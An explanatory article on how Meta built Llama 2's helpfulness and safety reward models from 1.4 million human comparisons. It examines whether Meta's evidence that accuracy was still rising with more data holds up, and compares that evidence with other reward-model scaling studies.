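# Llama 2's reward models and the effect of adding more human preference data

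## How Meta collected the comparisons and trained two reward models

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models tuned on human judgments of which of two responses is better. Meta had collected about 1.4 million of these judgments in 14 weekly batches, and the reward models it trained to predict them were still becoming more accurate at the end. Touvron, Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that more annotation would bring more improvement in their paper on the project, *Llama 2* (2023).

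Pretraining teaches a language model to continue a document one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is different from answering questions. Meta first trained the model to answer questions with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers that people have written, and stopped after 27,540 examples. Its staff had compared 180 of the human answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. They concluded that annotators would be more useful comparing answers than writing them.

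Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Nobody can read every response the model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each prompt and response a single score. They train it on preference comparisons, each of which is one human judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert likens the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning because it provides the reward, except that in RLHF developers must learn the reward from people's choices.

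A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used in training) in which it scores the human-preferred response higher. Random guessing would get 50%. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, which reached 63.2% and 64.5% respectively on their own test sets. Those figures look low partly because many pairs are close calls, on which annotators also agree less.

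### From a prompt to a comparison

Annotators first had to pass four tests. In one, candidates graded answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt, and to pass they had to agree with Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. The preference data therefore comes from people Meta selected partly for sharing its idea of a good answer.

An annotator wrote a prompt and then saw two responses to it. Meta sampled them from two different variants of its chat model and varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, so that the responses would differ enough to offer a real choice. The annotator had to pick one and give a preference rating for how much better it was: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Most comparisons came from longer conversations (the average dialogue had 3.9 turns), and the earlier turns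 counted as part of the prompt. Meta chose this simple format over other schemes mainly because it let annotators cover a wider variety of prompts. Meta asked for easy prompts at first and harder ones as the chat model improved.

Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, because asking only which response was better would have mixed the two standards. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. For helpfulness, annotators considered how well a response met the request. For safety, they wrote adversarial prompts meant to draw out a bad answer on topics such as crime, self-harm or medical advice, sometimes using tricks like role play or a false premise, and then chose the safest response.

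The safety data also included a safety label for each pair. In 18% of pairs the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta excluded every pair in which an unsafe response was preferred to a safe one, because it believed people would also find the safer response better. That is a reasonable policy for a product, but it means the Safety RM was never trained on examples of people preferring an unsafe response to a safe one.

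The same tension between helpfulness and safety led Meta to train two reward models. Touvron and colleagues give the example of an explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme, which scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to advise on selling customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. On the helpfulness test set, the Helpfulness RM scored 63.2% and the Safety RM 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on the safety test set, where the Safety RM scored 64.5% and the Helpfulness RM 62.8%. Each model did better on the test set that matched its purpose, but these results don't show that two models are better than one, since neither was a joint model trained for both purposes.

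### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches to keep the reward models accurate as the chat model improved. Each improvement changed the kind of responses the reward models had to score, and this distribution shift can quickly reduce their accuracy. Before each new round of tuning, Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses from its latest chat models.

The batches grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons as Meta added annotators and the annotators got faster. The conversations and responses also grew longer.

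| Batch | Comparisons in batch | Running total | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

Meta collected more than half of the 1,418,091 comparisons in the last four weeks of collection. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter commentary on the release, put the cost at $8 million or more at market rates, after correcting a higher first estimate. It also reported no sign that Meta would release the comparisons or the reward models, so Meta's own account is the main evidence on both.

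Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from seven open-source datasets to its own data, for a total of 2,919,326. More than a million of these came from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and the rest included comparisons published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford. Meta had needed the open-source data to train its first reward models before its own annotations arrived. It kept the data afterwards because it saw no harm from it, and because a reward model trained on a broader range of comparisons might be harder for the chat model to exploit.

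Neither reward model was trained on all 2.9 million comparisons. The Helpfulness RM used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample drawn from Meta's safety data and the open-source sets "in equal parts", which could mean either that the sample was as large as the helpfulness data or only that its two sources contributed equally. The Safety RM's training data was 90% Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, all of which were used, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, because the ranking then has to depend on something other than safety.

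### From chat model to reward model

Meta started each reward model from a checkpoint (a saved copy) of a chat model, so the two share the same knowledge. If the reward model lacked facts that the chat model had, it could give high scores to made-up claims stated confidently.

A chat model ends in a layer, called a head, that scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Meta replaced this head with one that outputs a single number and kept the rest of the architecture the same. According to Lambert, the new head is usually a linear layer that takes as input the model's internal state at the last token of the response, after the model has processed the whole text.

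During training, the model scores the prompt with the chosen response and again with the rejected one, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to push the first score above the second. Meta used minibatches of 512 pairs. It went through the data only once because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments, with the model beginning to memorize its examples.

The rule for adjusting the weights comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcomes of paired contests. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen response to

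P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training looks for the weights that make the observed human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing −log P. Meta subtracted one more term, a margin m that depends on the preference rating:

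loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.313, without a margin. With a margin of 1, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693, the same as for a tie without a margin, and the lead must grow to 2 before the loss falls back to 0.313. The margin also increases the slope of the loss at a lead of 1 from 0.27 to 0.50, so training pushes harder to widen the gap. A pair that an annotator called "significantly better" thus needs a larger gap in scores to reach the same loss than a pair the annotator could barely separate. The margin is not used in testing, which checks only which response scores higher.

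### What the margin bought

Touvron and colleagues trained three versions of the Helpfulness RM, one without a margin and two with different margins, and tested them all on the same helpfulness comparisons.

| Preference rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
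| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The average gain of half a point is small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, so the test set had at most about 14,000, and the sampling error for a single accuracy figure on a set of that size is roughly 0.4 points. The error on the difference between two models tested on the same pairs should be smaller, but Meta reports no error bars. The pattern of gains is more persuasive than the average. Accuracy rose most on the clearest pairs, where the margin is largest, and the large margin reduced accuracy slightly on the near-ties.

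The margin also pushed scores towards the two extremes, and the large margin did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues saw this as a reason to work on calibration, since reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

A year later, Meta dropped the margin but otherwise kept the Llama 2 training objective. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its researchers attributed the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but they published no numbers for the comparison. They seem to mean that a model trained on more data already learns which differences are big, so the margin adds less. Annotators for Llama 3 still rated their preferences on four levels, but Meta now trained only on pairs in the top two, "significantly better" and "better". Meta thus used the ratings to select data rather than to set a margin in the loss, and a margin could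 have distinguished only the two remaining levels.

Another objection to the margin is that it relies on annotators' ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that people are poor at putting a number on the strength of a preference, and that annotators who agree on the better response may still rate it inconsistently. They propose showing an annotator two preferences and asking which is stronger. The score gap between the responses in the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one. One version of the method beat the nearest alternative by about 8 points of accuracy, and also beat a model that had the true margins. This evidence applies only indirectly to Llama 2, because the preference strengths in the experiment came from language models' scores and they trained the chat model directly, without a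 separate reward model. The most accurate version also improved on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones, the opposite of what Meta's large margin did.

### The safety loss

For the Safety RM, Meta added an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that teaches the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Touvron and colleagues do not give its formula. The extra term raised average accuracy on the safety test set from 63.7% to 64.5%, with small gains whether one, both or neither of the responses was safe.

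Recall changed far more, rising from 73.0% to 90.4%. It is the share of unsafe responses that the model scores below a threshold, here 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures could change by different amounts because the ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not tie a score of 0.5 to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. An extra term that deals with safety directly can do that.

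Some of the gain may come from lower scores across the board, which would catch more unsafe responses but also flag more harmless ones. Meta reports no false-alarm rate for either version. Still, the absolute level of the safety score mattered when Meta later trained the chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. If a response had a safety score below 0.15, or answered a prompt that Meta had tagged as risky, its reward was its safety score, however helpful it was. All other responses received their helpfulness score. A reward model can put nearly every pair in the right order and still be unsuitable for this use, because accuracy on pairs does not measure how high or low the scores are.

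## What the accuracy curve shows and what it leaves uncertain

The case for more annotation comes from a single chart. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on growing amounts of the weekly data, and plotted their accuracy for each of the 14 batches. Larger models were more accurate on a similar amount of data, and accuracy generally rose as data was added. They concluded that scaling "has not yet plateaued", meaning that more data of the same kind would still bring measurable gains in accuracy.

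The chart has two panels. One covers all test pairs and has tick marks from 52% to 64%. The other covers only pairs that annotators rated "significantly better", with marks from 50% to 80%. Meta did not list the numbers behind the curves, so readers can only estimate the accuracy after a particular batch by eye. Because the tick marks for all pairs span 12 points, accuracy on those pairs cannot have risen by much more than that from the first batch to the last.

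The horizontal axis counts only batches of helpfulness data. Meta published no such curve for the Safety RM, and safety data may behave differently. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found that accuracy scaled more predictably when they trained on helpfulness comparisons alone. They thought this was probably because their red-teaming data, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, came from a different distribution.

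Meta tested the effect of adding more safety data when training the chat model, not the reward models. The researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed, added from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples, and used the finished reward models to score responses from the six resulting chat models. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, but this gives no evidence on whether the Safety RM itself would have improved with more comparisons.

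### The accuracy Meta reached

The average accuracies of the final models hide a wide spread between clear pairs and close ones.

| Preference rating | Helpfulness RM on helpfulness test set | Safety RM on safety test set |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Average | 63.2% | 64.5% |

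For comparison, Meta showed the same pairs to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, and asked it to choose the better answer. Touvron and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 58.6% on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety, so Meta's reward models scored 4.6 and 6.4 points higher. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project scored 53.8% on helpfulness and 53.4% on safety. Another, SteamSHP-XL, scored 52.8% on helpfulness and 43.8% on safety, where guessing would average 50%.

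The comparison with GPT-4 favours Meta's reward models, since only they were trained on judgments by Meta's annotators. GPT-4 was asked only which answer was best, and was not told that annotators had picked the safer response in the safety pairs. Still, its scores suggest that general ability was not enough to predict these annotators' choices, and that the reward models had learned something specific from the preference data.

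Accuracy also depends on the test set. The Helpfulness RM scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on Stanford's, but 63.2% on Meta's. Meta's pairs were probably harder to judge. Greater familiarity with the other datasets can't explain the gap, because the model had trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data and only a sample of the open-source data.

### A batch is not a fixed amount of data

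The chart gives every batch the same width, although the batches differed greatly in size. The second batch quadrupled the running total, while the fourteenth raised it by about a fifth.

| Step between batches | Running total before | Running total after | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 5,561 | 22,633 | 4.07-fold | 2.03 |
| 3 to 4 | 52,779 | 88,985 | 1.69-fold | 0.75 |
| 6 to 7 | 196,106 | 280,494 | 1.43-fold | 0.52 |
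| 9 to 10 | 502,964 | 639,693 | 1.27-fold | 0.35 |
| 13 to 14 | 1,168,735 | 1,418,091 | 1.21-fold | 0.28 |

These totals combine helpfulness and safety comparisons. Meta doesn't report the split for each batch, so the helpfulness data alone may have grown at a somewhat different pace.

The last column matters because researchers often measure the benefit of preference data as a gain per doubling, the percentage points of accuracy added when the number of comparisons doubles. Meta's total doubled eight times between the first batch and the last, and four of those doublings were complete by batch 4. If every doubling added the same amount, the curve would rise steeply over the first four batches and then gradually flatten. Some flattening is therefore expected when accuracy is plotted by batch, and would not show that the models had stopped learning.

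A 12-point rise in accuracy over eight doublings of the data averages 1.5 points per doubling, and the true average was probably no higher. At that rate, the fourteenth batch would have added about 0.4 points. The last full doubling would have added 1.5 points, but it took about three and a half weeks and some 709,000 comparisons. A doubling at the start of the project took only 5,561 comparisons, so accuracy can keep rising even as each further point requires far more data.

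Part of the early rise in accuracy may come from longer training rather than from what the additional comparisons contained. The model makes one pass through the data in minibatches of 512 pairs, so the first batch of preference data provides only about 11 updates to its weights. At least five of those fall in a warm-up period, when the updates are still increasing in size. All 14 batches together provide about 2,770 updates.

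Touvron and colleagues do not say whether the models on the curve also trained on open-source comparisons. If they did, even the first model had plenty of data, and the relative growth from batch to batch was much smaller than it appears in the table. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a study of preference datasets, mentions a reward model that was still improving at 2.9 million examples. That number matches Meta's total with the open-source data included, but the axis of Meta's chart covers only the company's own helpfulness batches.

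### Later comparisons were harder

A test for a plateau would ideally add more data of the same kind, but Meta's data changed as it grew. The responses came from progressively better chat models, so annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. The share of pairs they rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, while the share they rated "significantly better" fell.

The prompts also became harder, as Meta had intended. Its researchers sampled 20 responses to prompts from each of the first 12 batches and scored them with a reward model. Both the highest and the median score tended to fall from batch to batch, which suggests the later prompts were harder for the chat model. The average example, counting the whole dialogue, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

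A shift towards close pairs lowers measured accuracy even if the reward model stays the same. On a test set with equal numbers of pairs in each rating, the Helpfulness RM's accuracies from the table above average 66.0%. On a set with 10% of pairs in the clearest rating, 20% and 30% in the next two, and 40% in the closest, they average 61.7%. The gap of about 4 points is a third of the range on the accuracy chart. Both mixes are invented, but the axis on Meta's chart of ratings runs from 10% to 40%, so shares of this size are realistic.

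The panel limited to "significantly better" pairs is a better place to look for a plateau because it holds the rating constant, which avoids most of this problem. However, it has fewer pairs, and annotators may have changed their idea of "significantly better" as they got used to stronger responses.

### Which pairs each model faced

Meta built its final test sets by pooling the comparisons it had held out from each batch. Touvron and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated every point on the curve from the final pool or only from the pairs held out up to that week. The two methods would distort the curve in opposite directions.

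If every point on the curve used the final pool of test pairs, the early models were tested on responses from chat models that did not exist when annotators made the training comparisons. Each new batch then gave the reward model examples resembling another fourteenth of the test set. Suppose, for illustration, that training on similar examples raises accuracy on those pairs by 5 points. Overall accuracy would then rise in a straight line, by about 0.36 points per batch, even if the volume of data had no effect. The curve would show no plateau, but the rise would end at batch 14, when no unfamiliar pairs remained, and more data of the same kind would add nothing.

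Such a gain would still have been useful to Meta, which needed reward models that could judge its latest chat model. But the reason to keep collecting preference data would then be distribution shift, rather than any benefit from a bigger dataset in itself.

If the test set instead grew along with the training data, later models were tested on harder pairs than earlier ones, and the curve understates how much they had learned. Rising accuracy would then be stronger evidence against a plateau, because it rose even as the test got harder. But the curve's first point would be based on at most 1,000 pairs.

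A model that had never trained on Meta's comparisons could help separate these effects. For example, if GPT-4's accuracy fell from one week's held-out pairs to the next, the pairs had probably become harder, and researchers could estimate by how much. But Meta's results table gives only one overall GPT-4 figure for each test set.

### Sampling error

Any accuracy figure also depends on which pairs happened to end up in the test set. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the standard error is

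√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 63% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a set of 1,000 pairs and 0.4 points for a set of 14,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it would run from roughly 60% to 66% on the smaller set and from 62.2% to 63.8% on the larger one.

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise because only the pairs that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up 10% of the test set, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point for 1,000 pairs and 0.3 for 14,000.

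On these assumptions, the 0.4 points that the fourteenth batch might have added are barely larger than the error, even with the biggest possible test set, so a small rise or dip at the last point means little by itself. A gain of 1.5 points over the last doubling of the data would be well above the error, so the evidence against a plateau has to come from the trend over roughly the last four batches. The trend is harder to read in the "significantly better" panel. If 15% of 14,000 test pairs had that rating, the standard error at 80.7% accuracy would be about 0.9 points for a single model.

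If accuracy rises together at all three model sizes, chance is a less likely explanation. However, the three models trained on the same comparisons, so an unusual batch could shift their accuracy in the same direction. Training is also somewhat random, so repeating a run on the same data can give a slightly different accuracy. Touvron and colleagues do not report any repeated runs.

### How much room annotators leave

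Even an ideal reward model would score below 100% accuracy, because people disagree about which response is better. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, a model that picks A will match a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. The highest accuracy possible on a whole test set is the average of these majority percentages across all its pairs.

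This ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, so a reward model can match an annotator's choices more often than another annotator would. In the example, both annotators choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so they agree only 58% of the time.

Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* puts reward models' accuracy on validation data at 65–75%, and attributes the limit to training data that mixes many people's preferences. Meta's 63.2% for helpfulness is just below that range. Meta does not report how often annotators agreed on its preference pairs, so we don't know whether 63.2% was close to the highest accuracy possible on them.

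Touvron and colleagues report annotator agreement for a different task. Three annotators compared a Llama 2-Chat response with one from another developer's model and rated the difference on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was lower when the two models were closely matched, which fits the idea that close pairs divide annotators. These figures can't provide a ceiling for the reward models' accuracy, because AC2 is not a percentage of matching choices and the responses came from a different set of models.

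The highest achievable accuracy probably fell during the project as close pairs became more common. The Helpfulness RM's 54.7% on "negligibly better / unsure" pairs may be near the best possible result, because the annotators were often unsure too. If the test set contained more and more such pairs, average accuracy could stay flat while the reward model kept learning. The Helpfulness RM seems to have more room to improve on the clearest pairs, where it got about one in five wrong, compared with only about one in 18 for the Safety RM.

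A cleaner experiment would shuffle all the comparisons, train reward models on random samples of increasing size and test every model on the same held-out pairs. Each sample would have roughly the same mix of ratings, prompts and chat-model versions, so mainly the amount of data would change. Only Meta could do this with the Llama 2 data, because it released the language models but not the comparisons. Collecting a similar set would not be easy either. Interconnects' commentary on the release described Meta's control over its data distribution as very hard to reproduce.

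## Whether other reward models keep improving with more data

Other developers have measured how reward-model accuracy grows with the number of comparisons, some under better-controlled conditions than Meta's. Early studies found that accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points with each doubling of the training data when the test data resembled it. Later studies used much more data, mostly with cheaper labels, and their results depend heavily on who or what provided the labels and on the choice of test.

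### Early measurements of the gain per doubling

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. They then trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over 3 points. Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 points. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was approaching the accuracy of a single human labeller. It could have improved further, since a reward model can match annotators' choices more often than another annotator would.

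OpenAI repeated the measurement a year later for a model that answers questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (2021) reported a gain of about 1.8 points per doubling of human comparisons, but only about 0.4 per doubling of the reward model's parameters.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether to spend money on more data or on larger models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on human judgments of helpfulness, and found that this formula roughly fitted the accuracy on held-out comparisons:

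accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would score 72%. The researchers do not state the base of the logarithm with the formula, but elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. Doubling D therefore adds 0.015 × ln 2, or 1.04 percentage points, and doubling P adds 0.007 × ln 2, or 0.49 percentage points.

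The fit has limits. Each model made a single pass through the data, and the researchers measured its accuracy at different points in that pass instead of training a separate model for each amount of data. They also left out pairs with the weakest preference rating, which removes many of the close comparisons that lowered Meta's scores. The formula worked only for helpfulness data. When they trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, behaviour changed too sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion for a simple formula to fit. They suggested this might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

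The table applies each study's gain per doubling to Llama 2's fourteenth batch, which raised the running total by 0.28 of a doubling.

| Study | Human comparisons of | Gain per doubling of data | Gain per doubling of parameters | Implied gain from Llama 2's last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 0.31 points |
| *WebGPT* | Answers based on web searches | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 0.50 points |
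| Anthropic's helpfulness fit | Chat responses | 1.04 points | 0.49 points | 0.29 points |

The studies agree better on the value of data than on the value of model size.

### Slow growth or a plateau

These figures can only illustrate what might have happened with Llama 2, because the slopes come from other tasks, other annotators and much smaller datasets. At 1.1 points per doubling, Llama 2's eight doublings would have added about 9 points, which fits within the 12-point span of the tick marks on Meta's chart. The last batch would have added 0.3 points, which is no more than the likely sampling error.

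Over a few batches, a slow logarithmic rise and a plateau look nearly the same. The data grew by 0.57 of a doubling between batches 12 and 14, so a curve still rising at 1.1 points per doubling would have ended only 0.6 points higher than one that stopped rising after batch 12. Telling them apart takes another doubling or two of the data. To gain the next 1.1 points, Meta would have needed another 1.4 million comparisons, or nearly six more weeks of collection at the pace of its last batch.

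A logarithmic rise also can't continue forever. Anthropic's formula would pass 100% after 27 more doublings of the data, but disagreement among annotators limits accuracy to well below that. If the limit were 75%, for example, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach it at about 600,000 comparisons. Formulas fitted to fewer than 100,000 comparisons can't show whether accuracy keeps rising past a million.

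### The gain depends on the dataset and the test

The gain from each doubling of training data can vary with the dataset and the model. For *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, researchers from Stanford and Apple trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large shares of each of four public preference datasets, which ranged from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. On held-out examples from the same dataset, average gains were largest for SafeRLHF, a safety-focused dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones.

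The researchers also calculated how much of each dataset a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 10 to 25% was enough, but the model could still have been improving steadily after that. If its final accuracy were 70%, for example, the 95% mark would be 66.5%, leaving 3.5 points to gain from the rest of the data. Going from 10% of a dataset to all of it takes 3.3 doublings, and going from 25% takes two, so the gain would be 1.1 to 1.8 points per doubling, which is about what the early studies found.

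More training data helped less on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety, it often failed to raise the same models' scores and sometimes lowered them. A dataset's relevance mattered more than its size. SafeRLHF produced the best safety scores at every sample size, and 10,000 of its examples did better than 140,000 of Anthropic's.

Meta's accuracy curve is closer to the first kind of test, because Meta's annotators supplied both the training and the test comparisons. A rising curve therefore shows that the reward model is getting better at predicting those annotators' preferences, but it may or may not be getting better at judging responses in general.

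Who gives the feedback may matter too. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many different people, to train a set of basic reward functions that could be combined differently for each user. Performance, measured by ROC AUC, rose consistently with more training data and with larger models. ROC AUC summarizes how well scores separate two classes across all possible thresholds, so the gains can't be converted directly into points of accuracy.

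### Fifteen million forum votes

The studies that varied only the amount of purpose-collected human comparisons used fewer than about 200,000, a seventh of Llama 2's total. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used about 15 million, far more than Llama 2, by drawing on votes that people had already cast on StackExchange. The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

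The models were tested on 12 datasets from other sources, using loss, not accuracy, as the measure. Loss, which training minimizes, depends on how far apart a model scores two responses as well as on which one it scores higher. The loss is 1.31 if a model scores the better response 1 point below the worse one and 3.05 if the gap is 3 points, although each counts as one error in accuracy. Loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays flat or improves.

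The results differed by type of test:

- **Adversarial tests** contain responses with planted errors, or well-written responses that miss the point. Loss fell steadily with more data at all three model sizes, following a power law, which means that each doubling cut it by a similar fraction.
- **Objective tests** have answers that can be checked, in areas such as mathematics and coding. The 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently with more data. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any.
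- **Subjective tests** ask which response a person or an AI judge preferred. Loss soon levelled off or began to rise at every model size.

The subjective tests are the closest to Llama 2's. They included votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and judgments by trained annotators and GPT-4. More preference data seemed to stop helping on these tests well before 15 million pairs, but Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs kept rising. The models were still learning to predict StackExchange voters' preferences, but what they learned didn't carry over to other people's.

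Part of the reason was style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. When the preferred answer was the longer one, their accuracy soon reached 82% and stayed at about that level. When it was the shorter one, their accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. As the models came to favor long answers less, they agreed less with judges who preferred long answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. But more training data still brought no improvement, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

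Forum votes helped a little on subjective tests once the models had also trained on more typical preference data. Training on the forum pairs first raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Chatbot Arena votes from 63.3% to 64.9% when the other data was about 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators. With a different dataset of about 800,000 pairs, the gain was smaller, from 66.2% to 66.8%.

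The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general way of representing preferences. A single drop in one run is weak evidence for that explanation, but it does show that progress can be uneven, which is another reason not to read too much into a flat stretch.

### Pooling labels of different quality

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that adding public preference data improved their reward model only when the data was curated. They started from a model trained on a small, carefully filtered set and added pairs from more than 40 public sources. Even 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not produce a better model than the one they started with. Curated pairs kept raising average accuracy on several outside benchmarks, and the largest gains came when the team added the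 most data.

Curation had two stages. In the first, people checked pairs, and language models labelled similar ones using the human decisions as examples. In the second, the team used its reward models to find labels that looked doubtful and had language models judge many of those again. The team also reused discarded pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, which improved the scores further. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

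Liu and colleagues put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so the 12 million pairs added in the second had other kinds of labels. The added pairs did not help, but this is weak evidence about whether another million judgments from trained annotators would.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tested human checking directly. The starting model averaged 71.0% across the benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points. Human checking added 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each example, search engines and AI assistants. Tests before the human checking had already shown differences of up to 0.6 points between the three groups of pairs used for it, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise. The 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained that way and suggests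 that better judgments can help as much as several doublings of the data.

Another option is to keep all the data but give some examples more weight. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, gave every training pair an initial weight of 1. They then calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on a small, high-quality target set, adjusted the weights accordingly, and repeated the process.

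They tested this on 45,000 human comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and 110,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With equal weights, the combined data gave no lower loss on held-out pairs than the human comparisons alone, despite being more than three times as large. With learned weights, which let the training procedure discount the less useful labels, the combination did better than either source by itself.

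Weighting also helped when all the labels came from people. A model trained on 155,577 Arena comparisons had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding pairs, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both responses the same score. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557 without adding any training pairs, but they required several thousand target pairs from the same fields, which gave the model extra information about the preferences it was tested on. Most of these experiments used a model with half a billion parameters, but the learned weights also helped models with up to 7 billion.

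Some researchers now do without human labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to choose the preferred responses. This makes the labels consistent but removes the disagreement that limits accuracy on human data. The study also measured how much reward could be gained by optimizing against the trained models, not how accurate those models were. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* built preference pairs from the beginnings and endings of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average. A reward model can evidently learn a lot about quality without human comparisons, but gains on a benchmark don't show that it would predict a particular group of annotators any better.

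### A judge that needed only 3,000 examples

The clearest plateau in the recent work comes from a different kind of model. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to write a rubric, a short list of criteria for comparing two particular responses, and another to apply it. The second model, the judge, explains its reasoning in words and then picks the better response. Its average accuracy on three outside benchmarks rose markedly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then stayed roughly level up to 20,000. The rubric writer levelled off even sooner. Paired with an untrained judge, it reached an average accuracy of 85.6% after 1,000 examples and 86.0% after 12,000.

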